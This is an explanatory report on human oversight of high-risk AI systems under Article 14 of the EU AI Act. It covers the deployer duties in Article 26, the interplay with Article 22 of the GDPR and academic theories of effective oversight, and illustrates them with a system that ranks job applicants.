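# Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and the information it requires

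## What Article 14 requires, of whom, and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems mainly according to how risky their use is. It bans a few practices, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most systems alone. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or border control. One of these requirements is Article 14, "Human oversight", which obliges the companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use, and can overrule or stop them.

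Article 14 does not require that an independent person be able to check the information this oversight relies on, and it does not contain the phrase "verifiable information". The legal text does not settle whether oversight can be effective without such a check, so any answer is an interpretation of the law.

### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first, based on product safety law, applies if the system is a product, or the safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws in Annex I (such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts), and that product must be assessed by an outside body. The second is based on Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

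Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, the use its maker has in mind. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this purpose can be found in the instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. A maker cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service if its examples and marketing promote them.

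The example throughout is a system that ranks job applicants, which a software company sells to employers. One employer receives four hundred applications for a post and feeds the CVs into the system, which scores each one. A recruiter gets a list sorted from highest score to lowest and invites the first fifteen people to interview. Recruitment and selection fall under point 4(a) of Annex III, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The example is useful partly because it is undramatic. Nobody is physically hurt, the recruiter formally decides, and the typical harm is that a qualified person doesn't get a call or find out why.

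The system is still high-risk even though a recruiter is involved. The European Commission reasons in its draft guidelines that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, so it "has no effect on the classification". A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding human oversight, which high-risk systems must have anyway.

Article 6(3) contains one narrow exception, which lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, or only improves something a human has already finished. How people work with the system can count as evidence that its task is this limited. But the exception never covers a system that profiles people, and software that scores candidates from their personal data almost certainly profiles them. Selling the ranking system as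 separate modules for reading CVs, scoring them and sorting the scores would not help either, because the Commission would treat linked modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It applies the same principle to AI agents, which pursue a task through a series of their own actions.

These guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026. Its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and a lawyers' briefing of 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), still refers to the draft. The compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has promised adoption by the end of the year, but the Commission's consultation page gives no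 date. Even the final text will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The point about human involvement would probably survive any redraft, because Article 6(2) depends on the listed uses and contains no exception for systems with a person at the end of the process.

### Provider, deployer, operator and overseer

The provider is the person or body that builds an AI system, or has one built, and markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. In the example, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the employer.

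A deployer need not control the technology. The Commission took this view in its guidelines on a different part of the Act, the transparency rules of Article 50. *Label Me This* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, summarises the test as taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. An employer that rents the ranking system as a web service is therefore a deployer even if it cannot change the code. The Commission also concluded that a company is not a deployer if it hires an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. By the same logic, if an employer hands a vacancy to a recruitment agency and leaves those decisions to it, the agency would have the deployer's duties.

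In the Act, "operator" is the collective term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. It does not mean the person who oversees the system. The Act's phrase for such people is "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", which this report shortens to "overseers". In the example, the overseer may be the recruiter who reads the list, but the wording also allows the employer to appoint someone else, such as a supervisor who watches the system's results across many vacancies.

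Under Article 25(1), an employer takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants could take on these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted technical access for testing. The original provider does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that does so anyway has to meet Article 14 with whatever information it can find for itself.

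### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 is one of a set of requirements that apply to the system as a product and so address the provider first. The others cover risk management (Article 9), data quality (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11), automatic event logging (Article 12), the information that the provider gives the deployer (Article 13), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The wording discussed below comes from the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

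Under paragraph 1, the core of Article 14, the provider must design and develop the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that natural persons can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The requirement concerns what the design makes possible, so a ranking system can satisfy it on the day of sale and then run for a year with nobody watching it. In that case, the fault would lie with the employer. How much paragraph 1 requires depends mostly on the word "effectively", which the Act does not define.

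Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For the ranking system, the obvious risk is discrimination. The aim covers both use for the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is by definition use outside that purpose. If the software company built its system to rank applicants for office jobs, it should expect some customer to use it to rank applicants for nursing jobs. Paragraph 2 also singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, so oversight is partly a backstop for risks that better data and more testing have not removed.

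Paragraph 3 provides for two types of oversight measure. The provider builds the first type into the system before sale, when that is technically feasible. It identifies the second type before sale for the deployer to carry out. In the example, a screen that displays the grounds for each score would be a built-in measure, while the employer would carry out an instruction that a second recruiter read a sample of the low-ranked applications. The provider may use either type or both, so a system with few built-in controls is not automatically unlawful. In both cases the provider has to work out the measures and cannot leave that to its customers.

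Paragraph 4, the longest and most concrete, requires the provider to supply the system to the deployer in a way that gives the overseer five abilities.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | Know that scores are unreliable for people who have changed careers; notice when applicants from one school all drop down the list |
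| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much (automation bias) | Remember that the first fifteen names may look convincing simply because they come first |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, with the tools and methods available | Know whether a score of 80 predicts performance in the job or measures resemblance to past hires |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Invite the applicant in place 212, or set the whole list aside |
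| (e) | Intervene in the operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state | Break off a faulty run before the scores reach the managers who will act on them |

Points (a) to (c) concern what the overseer knows and keeps in mind, while points (d) and (e) concern what the overseer can do about it. Point (b) requires only that the design help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. It does not expressly require the overseer to resist it. Point (d) lets an overseer, such as a recruiter, overrule any score, but Article 14 does not require the overseer to examine the basis for each one.

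Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

How much a provider must do depends on two qualifiers. Under paragraph 3, the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under paragraph 4, the provider must enable the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". A system that acts by itself, or whose mistakes are grave, therefore calls for stronger measures than one that drafts suggestions. A provider may also argue that some ability matters little for its product. The maker of a surgical robot could not reasonably say that a stop button adds almost nothing, but the maker of the ranking system could, because its program runs for two minutes and changes nothing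 until somebody reads the result.

Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, argue of an earlier Commission paper that there is only limited room to choose mild measures, because the systems in question are all high-risk. The point carries over to the Act and seems right. The qualifiers bear on the means and intensity of oversight, and it would be hard to defend reading them to mean that the overseer of a high-risk system need not understand its relevant limitations or may not disregard its output. Beyond that minimum, the Act has no scale for how much oversight a system needs, and the provider is the first to judge this for its own system.

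### The deployer's duty in Article 26(2)

A provider can build an override button, but it cannot give a junior recruiter the authority to use it. That falls to the deployer, whose obligations are in Article 26. Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. Article 26(2), as Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces it, requires the deployer to assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the necessary support.

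Article 26(2) requires the overseer to have competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter without competence or training cannot tell whether a ranking is sound, and one without authority may see a problem but still have to follow the list. Support is the vaguest condition, and presumably includes time and someone to ask for help. Effective oversight needs both a system designed for it, under Article 14, and a suitable person to carry it out, under Article 26(2).

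Article 26(3) still leaves the deployer free to organise its resources and activities. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits the number of cases per overseer or sets a minimum time for each. An employer that gives one trained and authorised recruiter a single afternoon to review four hundred ranked applications has chosen the right sort of person. It is less clear that the employer has given the recruiter the necessary support, and the text alone does not settle the question.

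### How the wording came about

Human oversight was part of European AI policy before the AI Act was proposed. Griesel and Matschak trace it through the Commission's 2018 strategy, the guidelines of its High-Level Expert Group on AI and the 2020 White Paper. The expert group treated oversight as one of several safeguards, and under its approach more intensive testing might make up for weaker supervision. The Commission listed possible forms of oversight in the White Paper. A human might review and validate an output before it takes effect, review it afterwards with the power to revise it, or monitor the system in operation and intervene or disable it in real time. Designers might also build in limits at which the system hands the decision over to a person. Validation in advance is the most demanding of these forms, and it appears in Article 14 only in paragraph 5, for biometric identification.

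The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already had the five paragraphs, the five abilities and the stop button, but it set a higher standard of knowledge. It required the overseer to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, which even the developers of a large neural network cannot do. The final version requires a proper understanding of the "relevant" ones. The proposal also obliged the user, as the deployer was then called, to follow the provider's instructions, but it had no counterpart to Article 26(2) and set no qualifications for the overseer.

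The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in December 2022. It inserted "appropriate and proportionate" into paragraph 4, added the exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum to paragraph 5, and introduced the deployer's duty to choose overseers with competence, training and authority.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, and several went further than the Council's. Parliament wanted the strength of oversight to reflect the risks, the level of automation and the context, and the present paragraph 3 follows that idea. It also wanted a system to halt in a safe state when stopped. The negotiators kept this requirement but dropped Parliament's exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risk. Parliament's demand that overseers have support as well as authority is now in Article 26(2).

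The final text omits one of Parliament's additions to paragraph 1, under which oversight was also "to allow for thorough investigation after an incident". Of all the changes to the text, this is perhaps the most relevant to evidence, because the addition would have tied the design of oversight to what someone could establish later. Article 14 as adopted covers only the period when the system is in use, while other articles of the Act deal with records and investigations.

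### When the rules apply

Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Article 26 follows the same timetable. Both articles will therefore apply to the ranking system from 2 December 2027.

The legislators postponed the dates mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching requirement. Without such a standard, the provider has to work out for itself how to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August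 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, including the work that bears on oversight. The new dates do not depend on the remaining standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the legislators chose fixed dates, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

The Omnibus did not amend Article 14 or Article 26. Its list of amendments includes neither, and the Commission's consolidated text of Article 14 shows no amendment. However, several changes to nearby provisions do affect them.

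For a product under Annex I, a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where the law for that product already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This power does not cover Article 26.

Article 14 no longer covers machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until those requirements are written, nobody can say how closely the oversight of an AI-controlled industrial machine will resemble that of other high-risk systems.

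The general duty of AI literacy in Article 4 is now weaker. Providers and deployers formerly had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) still requires the people appointed as overseers to have the necessary competence and training.

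The Commission's task of writing guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems now includes Article 26. Its draft of May 2026 covers only classification and leaves guidance on how to comply for later documents.

A transitional rule may matter more in practice than any of these amendments. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, this rule works by type and model, so if the software company lawfully sells one copy of its ranking system before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same model to new customers after that date without meeting Article 14. Because the rule covers "operators", employers who use that model would also be exempt from Article 26(2). However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities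 must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For private employers, much will depend on whether routine retraining of a ranking model counts as a significant change in its design.

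## What makes oversight effective, and how it differs from human involvement

The Act does not define "effectively", and "oversight" is hardly clearer. People use "oversight" for a clerk who approves every case, an engineer who watches a screen with a stop button beside it, and a general hope that humans will stay in charge. The differences have legal consequences. A recruiter who invites the top fifteen applicants on a ranked list has taken part in the decision, but she has not necessarily overseen the ranking system, and a court would not necessarily treat the decision as hers.

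### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers often speak loosely of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the two terms by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but they can step in to prevent, change or override it.

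A single setting can determine whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. Suppose the ranking software also drafts the rejection emails. If it waits for the recruiter's approval before sending them, she is in the loop. If it sends them after an hour unless she objects, she is on the loop. A well-known scale of automation, which orders designs by the machine's authority, places these two at neighbouring levels. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because if the recruiter does nothing, the emails are held in the first design and sent in the second.

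The answer also depends on which process we consider. The recruiter is in the loop for invitations, because no interview takes place without her, but she is at most on the loop for scoring, because the scores appear whether or not she does anything.

People on the loop can act at different times. The recruiter might watch a run and stop it. A supervisor might review three months of results and have the software company adjust the model. Or the employer might set limits beforehand, such as requiring the system to pass every CV with a long career break to a human, and revise them as it learns how they work. Baum and Laux count all three as corrective, but only the recruiter's intervention can change the outcome for an applicant whose CV is being processed.

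They then define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and intervene where necessary so as to reduce the risks substantially. On this view, oversight is a demanding kind of on-the-loop role. Someone who has to click "approve" four hundred times and does so without looking is in the loop but is not exercising oversight. A supervisor may be a good overseer without ever opening an individual application.

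This account is helpful as a description but a little too tidy as a reading of Article 14, and Baum and Laux say they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms. Paragraph 4(b) singles out systems that give recommendations for decisions people take, and those people are in the loop. Paragraph 5 forbids the deployer to act on a biometric match until two people have confirmed it. The Act therefore seems to allow one person to be both the decision-maker and the overseer.

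Baum and Laux accept that this happens and regard it as a problem for designers. A recruiter who needs the list to fill a post by Friday also has to judge whether to trust it. After a year with the system, she may also have come to see applicants the way it scores them, so that even her objections are based on its categories. They call this hybrid intelligence, as opposed to an arrangement in which the human could have reached the same judgement independently. They suggest having a separate person review overall patterns, and building tools that show the front-line user where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They do not expect either measure to remove the tension.

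### Meaningful human control

A fourth notion comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and diplomats called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase its best-known definition in 2018, which sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Tracing requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

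A system can have human oversight and still fail these conditions. Suppose an employer wants the most capable applicants, but the ranking system has learned to favour people who resemble past hires. The system fails the tracking condition even if an alert recruiter supervises it with every tool Article 14 could require. A system might also track the right reasons very well with nobody watching it during use. The tracing condition fails when no one understands both the model and the job well enough to answer for the result. This is common with purchased software, because the company's engineers don't know the job and the recruiter doesn't know the model.

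Meaningful human control is therefore a property of the whole arrangement, including choices made years before the system went on sale. Article 14 does not use that phrase, and it requires something narrower, that particular people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. Writers on safety engineering use the phrase in yet another sense. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, define it as humans being able to control a system well enough to avoid accidents, given human abilities and limits. They prefer it to the Act's notion because it covers design, staffing and learning from accidents. Their definition has no tracing condition, so anyone who meets the phrase in a policy document has to check which meaning the writer intends.

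### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, has had a rule on human involvement since 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

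Read literally, this rule can be avoided by putting a human at the end of the process, since the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. The leading case on how far that works is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

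The German court that referred the case saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing. The lender would have to explain it but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. Under the operative part of the judgment, as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons, producing a score counts as automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes a finding that mattered to the ruling, that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court also held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in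 principle, so it applies even if the individual never invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out. The Court left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

In SCHUFA, the machine and the human were in different companies. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which both were in the same company, the ride-hailing firm Uber. Drivers had sued Uber for closing their accounts after its systems picked up signs of fraud. Uber said that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed because Uber had not shown that the reviewers had suitable qualifications and knowledge, or that they had spoken to the drivers. It concluded that the reviewers' part amounted to little more than a symbolic act. The burden of proof mattered because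 Uber could say that people had reviewed the cases but could not show what the review consisted of.

### Why meeting Article 14 does not settle Article 22

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, after SCHUFA, complying with the AI Act does not guarantee that an employer also complies with Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities said in a 2021 joint opinion on the proposed Act that qualified human oversight could help ensure respect for the right in Article 22. In SCHUFA, however, the Court looked at the whole process of granting a loan and asked what in fact determined the result. The AI Act, by contrast, regulates how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises its use. A recruiter may have training, authority, an override button and full awareness of automation bias, and still follow the ranking nearly every time.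 The employer would then have met its duties under the Act, but the ranking might still be an automated decision under the GDPR.

How far SCHUFA applies to the ranking example is open to argument. The employer runs the software itself and so holds both the score and the final decision, which narrows the gap in legal protection that worried the German court. An employer could argue that SCHUFA covers only scores that one company passes to another. That defence seems weak against most of the applicants. The recruiter looked at fifteen names and invited them, but nobody did anything for the other 385, and recital 71 of the GDPR gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example of what the rule covers. The defence would be stronger against the fifteen and any lower-ranked applicant whose CV she read.

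Complying with Article 22 does not ensure compliance with Article 14 either. If every applicant explicitly consents to a fully automated ranking, the employer may fall under an exception to Article 22, but the system remains high-risk and must still allow effective oversight. The system must also allow effective oversight when a manager reads every CV and gives the score little weight. Her decisions are not solely automated, but she may not know that the scores have drifted since the last update, and a less careful colleague may be relying on them.

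The kind of software matters under both rules. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation document, notes that meaningful intervention is generally easy to organise where a program follows fixed rules. A reviewer can check whether "reject anyone without a driving licence" makes sense for the job and whether the program applied it correctly. A machine learning system works out the link between input and output itself, so the reviewer may have no rule to check. Laux and Ruschemeier add that an outsider can almost never prove that a human made a given decision. Both laws therefore depend on how a person actually handled the decision, which usually only the employer can know.

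### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what "effective" means. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She must have epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. She must have self-control, so that she can decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Finally, she must have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk with due regard for everyone it concerns.

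The easiest way to judge the conditions is to start with a case where oversight works and remove one condition at a time. Suppose the ranking system has begun to mark down applicants with career breaks. The recruiter notices that several strong candidates are ranked oddly low and finds that they have all had career breaks. She sets the list aside, reads the CVs herself and reports the fault to the software company.

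An overseer may also have a control that has no effect. The recruiter clicks "withdraw list", but the hiring managers' software has already imported the scores and does not process the withdrawal. She knows what is wrong but cannot correct it. Sterz and colleagues call such controls pseudo-options and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive, such as a stop button that would halt an entire production line. Organisations can create pseudo-options without any technical fault. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a Polish case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers had the formal right to change the classification, but some local managers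 discouraged this and others prohibited it. The right was a pseudo-option where managers prohibited its use. Discouragement is a different failure, because the adviser still has causal power but has a reason not to use it.

In the second variation, the button works but the fault is hidden. The recruiter sees only a name and a score, nothing on the screen links low scores to career breaks, and too few applicants are affected for her to notice a pattern. She can still override the system, but she has no reason to do so for one applicant rather than another. The EDPS gives a graver example, the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a system that could push the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had received little information and inadequate training about the system, and they struggled to override it in the emergencies that led to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Epistemic access does not require complete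 knowledge. The recruiter does not need to understand the model's mathematics if she can see that career breaks lower the score and that setting the list aside would help.

A person can have the means and information to oversee a system but fail because boredom makes them stop paying attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. Something similar happened in March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone, and that Uber's design did too little to keep a driver's attention on the road. Her failure could be described as a lack of self-control or as no longer intending to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues concede that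 the carelessness people learn from a reliable machine fits either description. In both cases, it would be unwise to rely on telling the next driver to concentrate.

Lastly, the recruiter may have an incentive not to intervene. Suppose she gets a bonus for every post she fills within ten days, and would lose it if she read the low-ranked CVs. She can see the fault and could act on it, but the bonus gives her a reason not to. Something similar happened on a large scale under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automated matching of income data to claim back welfare payments between 2016 and 2019. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but internal targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees passed them on without a proper review. Incentives can undermine oversight in this way without anyone being malicious. Sterz and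 colleagues point out that even an ordinary hiring manager has a conflict of interest if her job is to find the best candidates and her oversight duty sometimes requires her to invite people who look weaker on paper.

The four conditions overlap in practice. A bonus for speed gives the recruiter the wrong aim and also takes away the time she needs to find anything out. The list still helps diagnose failures of oversight because remedies for one defect tend not to fix another. For example, explaining each score doesn't help if the button she would use to intervene doesn't work, and more training won't overcome the incentive that a bonus creates.

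Article 14 covers the conditions unevenly. Sterz and colleagues match points (d) and (e), on overriding and stopping, with causal power and self-control, and points (a) and (c), on understanding and interpretation, with epistemic access. Automation bias, in point (b), involves both epistemic access and self-control. They also note that paragraph 4 mentions the system's output but not its input. A recruiter who does not know that the software failed to read half of a CV can hardly interpret the score. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the text, which regulates people's actions rather than their motives. Article 26(2) would let an employer appoint a competent, trained and authorised recruiter and then pay her by the number of posts filled. Perhaps the only ground for objecting would be that she lacks the "necessary support" the provision also requires.

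### Are the four conditions enough?

Sterz and colleagues present the conditions as jointly sufficient. The EDPS, which adopts the list in slightly different words, calls them only necessary. The more cautious version seems right, partly because of how the conditions are defined. They require "sufficient" causal power and "sufficient" knowledge, so if an alert and well-meaning overseer fails to prevent a harm, one can always reply that her knowledge was not sufficient. Read this way, the conditions can never turn out to be inadequate, but they give an employer little guidance in advance. If they are read in the more ordinary way, as a description of what a well-prepared person has at her desk, all four can be present and the harm can continue.

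The software might rank women slightly lower at each of forty employers. Every recruiter could understand how the scores work in general and sincerely want to be fair, yet miss the pattern because each list looks plausible and is too short to reveal it. A recruiter could also meet every condition set by Sterz and colleagues but be a worse judge of applicants than the software. If she often overrides it in good faith, weaker candidates get the interviews. Sterz and colleagues mention that people override accurate outputs out of confidence in themselves, but their conditions cover good judgement only so far as "sufficient knowledge" includes it. They leave competence out of the definition because, they argue, a competent overseer is simply more likely to meet the other conditions.

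They also argue that an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions, because causal power, knowledge and self-control are, on a common view, what makes someone morally responsible for an outcome. This link explains why it feels wrong to blame a recruiter for a fault she could not see. But a design that improves safety can also make people feel less responsible, as Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't blame me*, an experiment with 274 people. Each participant watched videos of a delivery drone's flights and had seven seconds to choose an action when the drone got into trouble. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the six possible actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. Participants with a single action available made better decisions than the other groups and felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Cutting the choice from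 six to four or two made no significant difference to either.

The participants presumably had little experience of flying drones, and nothing real was at stake. The study also measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. Its design still exposes a choice that Article 14 leaves open, because the task was safest when the human contributed only a click. Sterz and colleagues would deny that this is effective oversight, since the participant could at most decline to act. They seem right, because the added safety did not come from the person.

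Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effectiveness by its results. Their paper grew out of a 2025 seminar and shares two authors with the paper by Sterz and colleagues. They describe human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk sufficiently. Its effectiveness "is assessed by the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". They distinguish three levels of ambition. In a handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the human identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy, the most demanding level, requires the human to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones unchanged, ideally so that human and machine together do better than either would alone.

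This definition works well for both of the difficult recruitment cases. The recruiter who overrides good rankings fails the test of synergy, even if she is sincere. For the forty employers, Gaube and colleagues would add layers of oversight: someone who corrects individual outputs in real time, someone who studies the system's behaviour over weeks or months and can have it retrained, and someone who checks that the organisation meets its legal and contractual obligations. Someone at the second layer should be able to see the pattern that no recruiter can, if they have data from enough employers.

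Defining effective oversight by its outcomes also has problems. Harm is often rare, delayed or invisible, and rejected applicants seldom learn what they lost. Measuring an overseer's effect requires comparing what happened with what the same system would have done without her. A recruiter who watches a faultless system for a year prevents no harm. It would be odd to call her ineffective if she would have caught a fault, but the outcomes would be the same if she had paid no attention.

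The two definitions are probably best used at different times. A provider has to satisfy Article 14 before it sells the system, when there are no outcomes to measure, so it can only build for conditions such as those of Sterz and colleagues. Once the system is in use, results are the natural standard, because the aim of oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks. If an overseer meets every condition but catches none of the faults that occur, there is good reason to doubt the conditions or how they were checked.

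### Fink's markers and roles

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, organises the Act's requirements differently in a chapter on Article 14 that appeared in May 2026. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises her three markers of effective oversight as the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment. Authority corresponds roughly to causal power, and comprehension to epistemic access. Her third marker concerns the workplace, whereas the other two conditions in Sterz and colleagues, self-control and fitting intentions, concern the person. Sterz and colleagues do discuss time pressure, job design and conflicting roles, but as factors that help or hinder their four conditions.

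Fink's version is more practical for a regulator because an inspector cannot observe whether a recruiter wanted to be fair, but can find out how many applications she had to process in an afternoon and what her bonus depended on. It also places the fault with the employer, where it usually belongs. The staff who approved Robodebt notices without scrutiny had the wrong priorities because their managers had set them. A theory that locates the defect in the employee's intentions is accurate but incomplete, and an employer could easily use it to blame her. Fink's version does not account for the rare overseer who has time, support and no bad incentives but discriminates anyway.

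Fink also distinguishes output-oriented, process-oriented and accountability-oriented roles for the human. In the ranking example, a recruiter in the first role would try to improve the list, in the second she would make sure that applicants are treated properly along the way, and in the third she would answer for the decision. Fink argues that an organisation should decide which of these roles it wants and then give people tasks they can do well. She does not think double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's outputs is such a task, and the experiments on automation bias largely support her. Officials often carry formal responsibility for decisions that they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence, which she describes as setting the human up for failure.

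### Oversight as a fair hearing

Oversight that exists only to reduce errors may have little value if humans are poor at catching a machine's errors. Fink justifies human involvement differently, calling the human the "ear" to which people affected by a decision are entitled. In a talk to the European Ombudsman, reported in Leiden University's *Melanie Fink Presents on 'Good Administration in the Age of AI'* (2025), she based human involvement on the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and on the values of legitimacy and human dignity behind it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues that automated systems may overlook individual circumstances and reduce people to data points, and that in the public sector they may deprive people of decisions that are fair, justified and open to challenge.

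The two views differ most clearly if the ranking system makes fewer mistakes and discriminates less than any recruiter. On the risk-based view, an applicant ranked 212th who gets no human attention has lost nothing, and adding a recruiter who occasionally overrides the list makes the outcome worse. On the dignity view, she has still lost something. She spent three years caring for a parent, which the system counted as a gap, and she had no chance to explain this to anyone who could understand what it meant. This is a loss even if the explanation would not have got her an interview.

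A good objection is that interviews are limited, so if a sympathetic recruiter moves one applicant up, another drops out who may have been the better candidate and who also had no hearing. It is hardly fairer to comfort those who complain at the expense of those who do not. Defenders of the dignity view can answer that everybody should have access to the hearing, and that courts and public authorities already give up some speed and consistency so that people can state their case. This answer is more convincing for a welfare benefit or an asylum claim than for a job at a private company. Article 41 binds EU institutions, not private employers, so Fink sees a role for laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act in extending similar standards to private actors.

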